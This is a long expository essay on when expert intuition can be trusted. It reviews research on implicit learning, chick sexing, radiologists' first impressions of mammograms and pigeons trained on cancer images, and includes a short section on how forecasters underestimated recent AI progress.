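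Kahneman and Klein also agreed that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a company will do well but be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap.

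In each case the professional uses much the same knowledge for both tasks but gets good feedback on only one. Success on that task then makes both the professional and observers more confident about the other. Skill at one task may even make someone worse at another. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that being an expert performer can make someone a less accurate judge of beginners, although competitions often choose judges for that expertise.

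Some professions seem better than others at recognising where their skill ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists often refuse to give opinions outside their field. They use standard methods, get clear feedback and suffer direct consequences if they are wrong. Klein adds that good physicians sometimes notice that a case fits no familiar pattern and deliberately search for the diagnosis. Kahneman accepts this, but both distinguish it from knowing whether one's own intuition is sound. A physician who can notice something odd about one patient may still be wrong about another who seems normal.

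### What remained in dispute

Kahneman and Klein described their remaining differences as more emotional than intellectual. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed stories about formal procedures that failed. They also had different hunches about how often professionals have compelling intuitions without the skill to justify them, and neither had data to settle the question.

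In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that major business decisions, such as entering a new market, have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, even though the environment is not highly predictable. Kahneman was warier, trusting a surgeon who had done the same operation many times but not an expert facing a problem that was unique or nearly so.

Klein and Kahneman disagreed about checklists for a similar reason. Klein liked them for repetitive tasks, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. In ambiguous situations, he argued, a checklist can specify what to do if some condition holds, but judging whether it holds takes expertise. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in ambiguous situations, to restrain their confidence. He had in mind questions about process, such as whether several reports all came from one source. He also advised people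 to postpone intuition until they had gathered the information. Klein worried that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights.

The evidence does not clearly favour either of them on this last point. Most scoring studies count errors on a fixed set of cases with a fixed list of cues, so experts have little chance to show the kind of insight Klein means. Researchers who use interviews collect insights but seldom count the errors.

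Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis raises a more specific difficulty for the feedback condition. They found that people's accuracy improved with practice, by an average of 0.18, but found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case contributed to this. Information about the task itself, such as how much weight each cue deserved, did help. Kahneman and Klein cite the meta-analysis for its findings on consistency but do not discuss its results on feedback.

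The two positions may be compatible. When outcomes are partly random, a good judgment sometimes turns out badly, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the judge used the right cues. Experiments with about 100 practice cases may be too short for people to learn the pattern, whereas a nurse sees far more patients over a career. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will develop good intuition just by finding out each time whether they were right.

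Kaufmann and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that working professionals often get little feedback. Patients switch doctors or don't return, and business managers may not know whether the feedback they get is accurate. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly predictable environment, but a physician who never finds out what happened to a patient can't learn from that patient. Larrick and Feiler add that even plentiful experience stops improving people once it no longer challenges them. Someone could play tennis against beginners for 10,000 hours and remain mediocre.

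The conditions are also hard to apply in advance. Kahneman and Klein admit that before Tetlock collected his forecasts, nobody knew how they would turn out. If an environment is judged unpredictable mainly because experts did badly in it, the first condition explains their failure afterwards but could not have predicted it. The argument about share prices avoids this circularity, and so would a formula that predicted well where experts did not.

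### Forecasting the progress of AI

A good record in one environment may also stop being informative when the environment changes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including some by superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

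Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. Systems reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them.

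Todd, a writer on AI who had been more optimistic than most, made the same kind of mistake. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how test scores grow. They tend to follow a curve on which moving from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as moving from 10 to 20, so a low score can rise very quickly.

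These misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than a dozen separate errors would be. Most of the forecasts were wrong in the same direction because progress was faster than expected, so the misses are closer to one large error. Todd had also taken part in the contest he was scoring. The forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by then.

Although some other forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026.

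The superforecasters' record on geopolitics did not give them an advantage on AI. They may have been applying sound habits, such as expecting unusual growth to slow down, in a period when it didn't. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved afterwards. He could see where he had gone wrong from new test results, which came out every few months. A researcher who predicts a breakthrough in 2054 would normally have to wait decades for similar feedback.

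## Laboratory experiments on learning rules one cannot state

Researchers who study nurses or loan officers can't be sure they have listed every cue those people use. In a laboratory, a psychologist can invent a pattern, see whether people learn it, and ask how much of it they can state. Psychologists call it implicit learning when people learn a pattern they can't state, perhaps without knowing that they have learned anything. Hardly anyone disputes that people improve at these tasks, but psychologists have argued since the 1960s about what people learn and whether they are aware of it.

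### Reber's artificial grammar

The American psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the best-known task in the 1960s. He wrote sets of rules, called artificial grammars, that generate strings of letters. This small grammar is simpler than his but works in the same way:

- Start with T or V.
- After an opening T, write one or more Ps. After an opening V, write one or more Xs.
- Finish with S or with VS.

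It generates TPS, TPPPS, TPPVS, VXS and VXXVS, among others, but not TXPS.

Participants first memorise some of the strings without hearing anything about rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they obey those rules. People typically sort 60 to 70 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50, but they can say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the grammar in abstract form.

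Sorting strings is a deliberate judgment, however, and Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024) tried to measure learning without one in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*. Participants heard three nonsense words, such as "bek kiv jat", and clicked on each word as they heard it. In the first experiment, "jat" always came last when "bek" came first, so anyone who had learned this should have clicked on the last word faster. The team found little sign of learning in three experiments, although earlier researchers had found learning with similar tasks.

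### The sugar factory

In 1984 the British psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. Each turn, the participant chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory produced. The goal was to keep output at 9,000 tons. The computer calculated output as

output = 2 × workers − previous output + chance

with output in thousands of tons, workers in hundreds, and a chance element of −1, 0 or 1.

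The factory is confusing because its output depends partly on the previous output. Leaving chance aside, suppose the last output was 7,000 tons. Employing 900 workers raises it to 11,000, and keeping all 900 brings it back to 7,000. To reach the target from 7,000 tons, the manager must employ 800 workers for one turn and 900 after that.

Practice made people better at controlling the factory but not at answering questions about how it worked. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, treats this as evidence that unconscious knowledge is independent of the knowledge people can put into words. But a participant could also do well by remembering particular cases, such as that 800 workers had been the right number when output was 7,000 tons. Someone with a few dozen such memories might be unable to answer a general question about workers and output. The neonatal nurses had a similar difficulty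 until an interviewer asked them about particular infants.

### Rules or familiar fragments

Reber's participants may not have learned his grammar at all. In the small grammar above, X never follows T, so someone who remembers only which letters appeared next to each other can reject TXPS. But that person would wrongly accept TPVXS, because each pair of neighbouring letters in it occurs in some legal string. The illegal strings people accept are therefore some evidence of what they know.

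*Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review by Newell and Shanks, cites several studies in which people seemed to sort strings by their similarity to whole strings they remembered, or by small rules of their own. These people could not state the experimenter's grammar because they had never learned it, so their failure to state it is not evidence that they were using it unconsciously.

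Reber also tested whether the knowledge was abstract by keeping the grammar but changing the letters, so that TPPPS might become MKKKB. People still benefited from their earlier training, which they could not have done if they had learned only particular letter pairs. According to Augusto, though, the benefit is usually incomplete, even when people know which new letter stands for which old one. People could also benefit without knowing the full grammar, because TPPPS and MKKKB both have one letter, then a second letter three times, then a third, and people are known to learn such patterns.

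More complex grammars are a harder test. Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, used several that resemble the grammar of a natural language. One had these rules:

- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A verb phrase is a verb, with or without a noun phrase after it.
- A noun phrase is a noun, with or without a relative clause after it.
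- A relative clause is a word like "who" followed by a verb phrase.

A noun phrase can contain a relative clause, which can contain another noun phrase, so clauses can nest inside one another. In "the dog who chased the cat that was hiding barked", the verb "barked" belongs with "dog", eight words earlier. Someone who had learned only which words appear next to each other would miss the connection.

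The experimenters replaced the words with nonsense syllables such as "wao" and "piu" and tested 161 students in Beijing. About half heard 168 grammatical sentences while counting the words in each, and the others, the control group, heard jumbled ones. All the students then heard pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and chose the one that sounded familiar. When the error involved words separated by a nested clause, the trained students chose correctly 65 percent of the time and the control group 53 percent. The trained students did as well on new sentence structures as on ones they had heard, but they were not reliably better than the control group at noticing errors in the most deeply nested clause.

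Rohrmeier and colleagues conclude that people unconsciously learned relations between classes of words, even when the words were far apart, and not just which words occur together. This is some of the better evidence that people can learn more than fragments. Still, 65 percent is far below what someone who knew the grammar would score. Surprisingly, the students detected errors between distant words better than errors between neighbours. The researchers suggest that an error spanning a nested clause may produce two odd joins instead of one, and a listener could notice these without grasping the structure.

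Rohrmeier and colleagues describe another team's longer experiment, which had a similar weakness. After practising for 30 minutes a day over nine days, participants could tell legal strings from illegal ones but could not say which letters went together. However, the legal strings had distinctive patterns of repeated letters, which participants may have noticed consciously.

### How to test whether knowledge is unconscious

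Researchers often judge whether knowledge is unconscious by asking people how confident they are in their answers. Under the guessing criterion, knowledge counts as unconscious if people do better than chance on the answers they call guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, it counts as unconscious if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

Suppose someone sorts 100 strings, feels sure about 50 of them, and gets 32 of the sure answers and 32 of the unsure ones right. This person has learned something, since 64 percent is better than chance, but cannot tell which answers to trust. If 40 of the sure answers and 24 of the unsure ones were right, the person would have some awareness of what they knew. The difference matters to anyone relying on these judgments, because in the first case the person cannot say when to get a second opinion.

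In a 2026 rhythm-learning experiment, *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations*, participants labeled each answer as a guess, an intuition, a memory or the use of a rule. Guesses (about 24 percent of answers) were right more often than chance, but answers attributed to intuition (about 37 percent) were not. The sample was only about 25 people, but the result suggests that labeling an answer "intuition" is a poor indicator of whether it draws on something learned.

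The guessing criterion can mislead because people may call an answer a guess whenever they are not fairly sure of it. Someone who is 55 percent confident in their answers and right 55 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but would appear to have unconscious knowledge if they called those answers guesses.

Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for a test of awareness:

- **Reliable:** factors that do not affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers.
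- **Relevant:** the questions should concern only the information that the behaviour depends on.
- **Immediate:** the test should take place during the task or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitive:** people should have the same cues and reminders when answering as they had when acting.

If participants in the sugar factory task were remembering cases, the questions may not have been relevant to the knowledge they used. Asking people for the rules of a grammar after a long sorting test may have the same problem, and may also come too late and be too insensitive to detect what they know.

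### The gambling task

A dispute about the Iowa gambling task, a card game, shows how much the choice of questions matters. A player draws 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but some also carry losses so heavy that the player loses $25 a card on average. In the other two, every card pays only $50, but the losses are smaller and the player gains $25 a card on average.

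In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that people began to favour the good decks before they realised which strategy worked best. The researchers paused the game after 20 cards and every 10 cards after that to ask players what they knew and felt about it. On average, players first voiced a hunch about the decks at around card 50, and nobody did so before card 30.

Newell and Shanks point out that the preference for good decks before any hunch was not statistically significant in the original data. Two later teams repeated the experiment with the same questions and did not find the preference at all.

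Tiago Maia and James McClelland, who led one of those repetitions in 2004, also tested a second group with more specific questions. Players rated each deck, estimated what they would win or lose over ten more cards, and named the deck they would choose if limited to one for the rest of the game. By card 20, 80 percent gave their highest rating to a good deck and 85 percent named a good deck. The players' stated preferences were more accurate than their draws, perhaps because they were still exploring the other decks.

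Maia and McClelland also corrected the scoring by judging each choice by the cards the player had seen. In the original game, the bad decks had few losses early on, so a player who drew from them might have been choosing sensibly on the evidence so far.

### Learning where to look

Sceptics have examined another task, contextual cuing, in even more detail. Participants search a screen full of Ls for a single T and report which way it points. Some arrangements recur many times and others are new. They gradually find the T faster in the repeated arrangements, but when later shown a mix of old and new ones, they often can't tell which are which. Many researchers took this as proof that the learning was unconscious.

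*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies with 181 statistical tests of awareness. If people had no awareness, about 5 percent of the tests should have been significant by chance, but 21.5 percent were. In the 96 tests with enough detail to calculate an effect size, people scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations above chance. Among the tests that were not significant on their own, the average was still 0.16.

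The typical test had 16 participants. If the true effect size is 0.31, a test that small has about a 21% chance of detecting awareness. An 80% chance would require 84 participants. Most of the original teams took a failure to find awareness as evidence that there was none, even though their experiments were too small to detect it reliably.

Memory for a few arrangements could explain how such weak awareness accompanies a large and dependable gain in speed. A participant who clearly remembers only two of the 12 repeated arrangements and guesses on the rest will call about 58 percent of the repeated ones familiar, and 50 percent of the new ones. That difference is hard to detect in a test of 24 questions, but the same two arrangements can still produce a measurable gain in average speed over hundreds of searches.

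Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, use babies' weights to explain why the two measures are hard to compare. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, and anyone who weighs a few hundred babies will find the difference. But weights within each sex vary by about 400 grams, so guesses of a baby's sex from its weight alone would be right only about 55 percent of the time. The same weights show a clear difference between averages but allow only very poor guesses about individual babies.

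The team therefore put both measures on the same scale. They calculated how well someone could tell old arrangements from new ones using only the search times, and compared this with how well participants recognised the old arrangements. In the experiment that made the task famous, d-prime was 0.24 for search times and 0.11 for recognition, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of the 20 studies, which had 56 conditions in total, showed a consistent advantage for search times, even though the researchers made several choices that favoured finding one. This removes the main reason to think that people had unconscious knowledge beyond what they could recognise, but it does not prove that they had none.

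Some researchers have tried to get around the problem by looking only at participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. These people also search faster in repeated arrangements, which seems to settle the matter. But Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose speed and awareness both came from a single store of knowledge, s:

speed gain = 100s + 30e

awareness = 0.3s + e

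Here e is random error, drawn separately for each measure. The average speed gain was 100 milliseconds. Among the simulated people with awareness scores of zero or less, it was still about 70, although the simulation contained no separate unconscious knowledge. Random error had lowered many of their awareness scores. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains this as regression to the mean: people chosen for an extreme score on one measure will usually be less extreme on another.

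Other researchers argue that learning must be unconscious if the people who learn most are not the most aware. In one experiment Shanks examines, the correlation between learning and awareness was 0.14 and not significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.62, so the data were compatible with a fairly strong relationship.

### Replies and newer evidence

McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, object to the sceptics' requirements because questioning people during a task may lead them to approach it consciously when they otherwise would not. They also cite their own group's experiment with a modified gambling task, which met these strict requirements. Participants learned to choose well before they could say what they knew, though the sample was small.

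More persuasive evidence comes from experiments in which people learned to press one of two keys in response to green squares. The correct key depended on the square's brightness or shade, but nobody told the participants this. The researchers then tested them on more extreme squares. Participants who had worked out what mattered did better the more extreme the squares were, as someone following a rule would. Participants who could not name the relevant feature responded most strongly to squares a little beyond the training squares and more weakly to those further out, as pigeons do in such tasks.

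McLaren and colleagues accept that their awareness test was not sensitive enough to meet the sceptics' standard. Even so, if regression to the mean explained the result, the unaware group should have looked like a weaker version of the aware group, but it showed a different pattern. This suggests that people can learn the task in two ways, although people who consciously compared each new square with ones they remembered might also produce the pigeon pattern.

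In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their response to critics, Shanks and Newell define awareness as knowledge that people can report under careful questioning. They reject the idea that psychologists should assume decisions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. But they acknowledge, as two other critics pointed out, that it is hard to establish that the knowledge someone reports led to the choice. A gambler might choose a deck because it feels good and then rate it highly because of the same feeling.

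Recent work on memory for repeated lists gives the sceptics more support. In 1961 the psychologist Donald Hebb found that people who recall many lists of digits gradually improve on a list that is repeated. Psychologists long considered this improvement implicit. *Revisiting Hebb* (Musfeld and Oberauer, 2026) analysed two experiments with about 300 people each, one using strings of consonants and the other arrays of coloured squares, and found that the gradual improvement was an effect of averaging across participants. Individuals showed no improvement for a while, and then some learned the list quickly.

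To find out when people noticed the repetition, the researchers asked after every trial whether the material had appeared before. Everyone who learned the repeated list noticed the repetition before they improved or at about the same time. People who said at the end that they had noticed no repetition did not learn the squares and improved very slightly on the consonants.

Musfeld and Oberauer also reanalysed three older studies in which awareness had appeared to make no difference. The original analyses had not taken into account that a repeated list is no easier than any other the first time it appears. When Musfeld and Oberauer included this, they found that awareness made a large difference in all three studies. But these experiments concern memory for one particular list, not a rule that applies to new cases, and asking about repetition after every trial may have encouraged people to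 look for it.

### Aware of the fragments, unable to give the rule

The sceptics, who doubt that people learn these regularities without any awareness, have the stronger case. But people may still be unable to explain their judgments. A participant may know that strings often began with TP and that a certain test string "has an X in the wrong place", and still be unable to write down the grammar. By the standard of Shanks and Newell, the neonatal nurses' knowledge may have been conscious all along, since careful questions brought it out.

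Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors showed only partial insight into their own judgment. General practitioners decided whether to prescribe treatments, such as cholesterol-lowering drugs, for 130 imaginary patients. The researchers worked out from these decisions how much weight each doctor gave to 13 facts about a patient. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of such weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Their choices included their own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

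In similar studies with other participants, the weights researchers inferred from people's decisions almost always predicted their later judgments better than the weights people stated. Part of the gap may come from the method, since people usually state their weights only once, after hundreds of judgments. When researchers instead used structured interviews to draw out the reasoning of 19 flight instructors, for 12 of the 19 the policies they described predicted their judgments better than the inferred weights did.

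## Perceptual skill in chick sexing, radiology and spotting AI-made text

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after they hatch, because males eat feed and never lay. Visible differences, such as the rooster's comb, appear only about a month later. Workers called chick sexers can tell males from females on the first day by looking under the tail. They have become the standard example of experts who cannot say what they see, and philosophers cite them as a case of knowledge without reasons. Commoncog's *Chicken Sexing and Perceptual Learning as a Path to Expertise*, an article for a business readership, tells the popular version of the story. A trainee guesses the sex of a chick, an expert says yes or no, and after a couple of years the trainee is almost always right, though neither the trainee nor the expert can explain why.

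### What one minute of instruction achieved

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference between males and females in a well-known set of 18 photographs of chicks' genitals. Then a newspaper profiled Heimer Carlson, a Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe asking Carlson to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. Once the two psychologists knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

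Biederman and Shiffrar put this rule on one sheet with a few drawings. They asked 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks to sort the 18 photographs twice, without telling them which answers were right. About half of them spent roughly a minute reading the sheet between the two attempts.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
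| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

After instruction, the novices also tended to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the professionals, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years, were also relying largely on the shape of the bead.

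The psychologists worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so novices may score lower than 84 percent on new ones. They also gave the sheet to people at one university and compared them with people at another, although the two groups started at about the same level. Still, the popular story seems to be wrong about the main cue. The cue could be put into words, but this took both a sexer who knew where to look and psychologists used to describing shapes.

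### Why professionals do far better on live birds

The novices could not do the professionals' job after a minute's reading. The photographs came from 1940s articles illustrating rare and difficult types. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated that if each type had appeared as often as it does in a real flock, the professionals would have scored 84 percent and the instructed novices 90. At work, the professionals reported a best accuracy of 99.4 percent, at 960 birds an hour.

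The psychologists guess that photographs leave out some of the information a sexer uses. With a live chick, the sexer can vary finger pressure to make the bead swell and shrink, which makes its shape easier to judge. In one photograph, the camera angle makes a female's hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals called the chick male. The novices had not learned to open a chick's vent without injuring the bird.

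The sexers had learned by sorting live chicks, which experts then checked, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. They estimated that they had reached 95 percent accuracy in two or three months but had needed about three years, at around a million birds a year, to reach their best. They spent most of the extra time learning rare types. One sexer counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard that there were more than 1,000. The rarest male type in the photographs made up 0.58 percent of males in a large sample, so someone sorting 1,000 chicks an hour would see about three of them an hour, and rarely two in a row. Biederman and Shiffrar thought that an album of rare types would speed up this stage, but they did not test the idea.

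One hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers one cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 1,000 chicks an hour, a sexer with 99 percent accuracy would have earned $6.40 an hour and one with 98 percent $2.80, while one with 97 percent would have lost 80 cents. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they could cut it open and look at its sex organs. Kahneman and Klein list this kind of quick, certain feedback as one of two conditions for skilled intuition, and few professionals get it.

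The feedback still had a gap, because some sexers hid possible mistakes by calling doubtful chicks male, presumably because nobody would raise the discarded birds and find out. The sexers had also learned to distrust one intuition. When a tray had produced far more males than females, they felt an urge to call the remaining doubtful birds female, but all of them said they resisted it.

### Ordinary recognition in an unfamiliar place

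Some sexers report seeing nothing. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, cites one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey argues that this is less strange than it sounds, because people also recognise a chair or a tiger instantly without being able to say how. The puzzle is why everyone learns to recognise tigers but hardly anyone learns to sex chicks, even though farmers kept poultry for thousands of years and had good reason to try.

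His answer is attention. People naturally look at the features that distinguish one animal from another, but they don't naturally look at a bump the size of a pinhead. Experiments on implicit learning suggest that people pick up a regularity only if they are attending to its features. On this account, a teacher or long observation directs the learner's attention to the bead, and the learner then unconsciously learns to sex chicks by it. That would explain how a sexer can have had explicit training and still be unable to explain a particular decision.

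Horsey also argues that experts who seem to recognise something as a whole are responding to its separate features. His best evidence comes from reading. Skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance, but when psychologists asked people whether "rows" was a flower, they often said yes, so they must have converted the letters into sounds without noticing. This shows that people can be wrong about how they recognise things, but it is only indirect evidence about chick sexing.

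Bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them identify a bird too far away to see in detail. Horsey tells of a crowd of experienced bird-watchers who gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz none of them knew. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that they had failed to recognise because it had lost its tail.

Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014), in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise*, report a result that fits Horsey's view. People usually identify a pictured dog as a dog faster than they identify its breed. Bird experts do the same with dogs, but they identify a bird's species as quickly as they identify the animal as a bird. Their expertise seems to make fine distinctions as easy as everyday ones. Shen and colleagues also warn that people's ratings of their own expertise do not always predict their performance.

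People who tell the popular story often add another about British aircraft spotters in the Second World War. Commoncog repeats the neuroscientist David Eagleman's version, in which the spotters could not explain how they recognised German planes, and novices learned only by guessing and hearing whether they were right. Horsey, drawing on a 1958 article about the training, says instead that the instructors had to develop their teaching methods partly by trial and error. Current courses tell soldiers which features to look for.

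### Radiologists' first impressions

The main cue in chick sexing turned out to be easy to describe. Nobody has yet described the cues behind radiologists' first impressions, which sometimes make them feel that a scan looks "bad" before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this feeling with 49 breast-imaging specialists in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. The specialists saw a series of mammograms (breast X-rays) for half a second each. In most of the experiments, they then clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality and rated how abnormal the scan had looked. The researchers left out obvious cancers.

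When the radiologists saw both of a woman's breasts, their d-prime was 1.14. Someone this accurate, shown one scan from a cancer patient and one from a healthy woman, would pick out the cancer patient's scan about four times in five. But the radiologists could not say where the cancer was. Their clicks landed in the abnormal area 21 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for random clicks.

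The radiologists may have been detecting cancer without seeing the tumour. When they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, d-prime was still about 0.6. Even when they saw only a tumour-free patch of tissue, about an eighth of a breast, it was between 0.33 and 0.40. They seem to have been responding to something present throughout the tissue of both breasts.

Evans and colleagues tried to identify the cue the radiologists were using. It is probably in the fine texture, because blurring away the fine detail reduced d-prime from 1.06 to 0.26. Asymmetry between the breasts could not explain the results, because the radiologists did as well with a single breast. Their ratings also had almost no relation to breast density, a known risk factor for cancer. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that measurements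 a computer takes across the whole image can predict how a radiologist will react to it. Someone may therefore eventually be able to describe the cue, even if only as a formula.

In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether the same impression could reveal a cancer before it is visible. They gave the half-second test to 23 specialists, using 40 scans of each of five kinds. The table gives the chance that a typical specialist would rate a scan of each kind as more abnormal than a scan from a healthy woman. Guessing would give 50 percent.

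| Kind of scan | Chance of rating it as more abnormal |
|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 81% |
| Two years earlier, with signs that the original readers had missed | 65% |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other | 64% |
| Two years earlier, with no visible sign | 56% |

On the last kind, 20 of the 23 readers scored above 50 percent. With so few scans, a reader who was only guessing would often score 56 percent or more, so the result is weak evidence of any one reader's skill. The readers also all saw the same scans. If the 40 women who later developed cancer happened to differ from the 40 healthy women in some irrelevant way, most readers would have separated the groups by that difference. Brennan and colleagues found that a few unusual scans did not account for the result, and that the groups did not differ significantly in density. They also found a clearer difference when they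 used only the ratings of the two best readers, but choosing readers for their success makes such a difference more likely.

Evidence from actual screening is consistent with this. Brennan and colleagues cite studies of women whom radiologists called back because something felt wrong, although they could find no cancer. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large or aggressive cancers as women who were not called back.

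The impression is still far too weak to use alone. About three in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. If a radiologist with a d-prime of 1.14 judged the scans of 10,000 women at a glance, and was equally accurate for women with and without cancer, the radiologist would flag about 21 of the 30 women with cancer and about 2,800 women without it. Evans and colleagues suggest using the impression alongside other evidence, and Brennan and colleagues suggest that it could prompt a second reading of a scan that otherwise seems normal.

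### Learning from right and wrong answers

People without medical training do no better than chance on these half-second tests. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, tried to teach 15 of them. The participants rated mammograms over nine sessions and, after each rating, learned only whether the scan was normal or abnormal, much like the trainee in the popular chick-sexing story. Twelve improved on every kind of scan. The researchers labelled nine of them "learners" because their scores rose steadily during training, and these nine improved even on scans with no visible tumour.

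Picking out the people who improved is bound to make the training look more effective than it was. The improvement also faded within a week. Raat and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that radiologists' first impressions are better among those who read more scans a year, but not among those with more years in the job. The skill seems to need continued practice.

Training has worked better for abnormalities that people can see. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained about 140 novices, mostly students, to spot broken hips in X-rays. After each mistake, the screen showed the image again, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one. Besides telling learners they were wrong, this feedback directed their attention in just the way Horsey thinks they need.

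The average student never became as accurate as doctors in their first or second year of radiology training, even after 1,280 images. The top five students in each group did much better, and Chen and colleagues estimate that students like these would need about 1,120 images, or 52 minutes, to match qualified radiologists. The researchers chose the top five from the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so luck in the first half did not inflate the result. But they compared the best fifth of the students with the average of only five radiologists, on the grounds that radiologists are also selected for ability. The task was also much narrower than a radiologist's job, since every image showed a single hip and half contained a fracture.

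The trials also tested which kinds of practice work best. To the researchers' surprise, students who trained only on difficult X-rays did worse than those who trained on fewer but more typical ones. Showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 different ones. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, found something similar with lung tumours. Novices who saw 30 pairs of X-rays six times became about as good at judging new ones as those who saw 60 pairs three times.

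### What pigeons learned and what they memorised

If feedback alone can teach a visual skill, the learner should not need language. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to peck one coloured button for cancer and another for harmless tissue, rewarding correct pecks with food. They then tested the birds on images they had never seen, giving them food whichever button they pecked so that they could not learn the answers during the test.

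| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous or harmless tissue on microscope slides | 87% | 85% |
| Tiny calcium deposits in mammograms, present or absent | 84% | 72% |
| Cancerous or harmless lumps in mammograms | 71% | 50% |

From the slides, the pigeons learned something general about how cancer looks. They did worse on new slides when the researchers removed differences in colour and brightness, so these were among their cues. With the lumps, which are hard even for radiologists, the pigeons only memorised the pictures. After 80 days of training, the two best birds were right about 80 percent of the time on the images they had trained on, but all of the birds were guessing on new ones.

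Each bird had trained on only 20 lumps, shown at various angles, and could have memorised them, since a pigeon can remember more than 1,800 images. A larger set might have forced the birds to look for a general cue, if there is one that pigeons can see. Anyone who watched only the training sessions would have thought that the two best birds were becoming skilled. Human trainees who practise on a small collection of cases could also seem more skilled than they are, both to their teachers and to themselves.

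Levenson and colleagues also compressed some of the slide images, as people do to make files smaller. The birds' accuracy fell from 94 percent to 79 percent with moderate compression and 73 percent with heavy compression, so a skill that seemed secure can weaken even when the tissue itself is unchanged. After 15 days of feedback on the compressed images, their accuracy was back above 90 percent.

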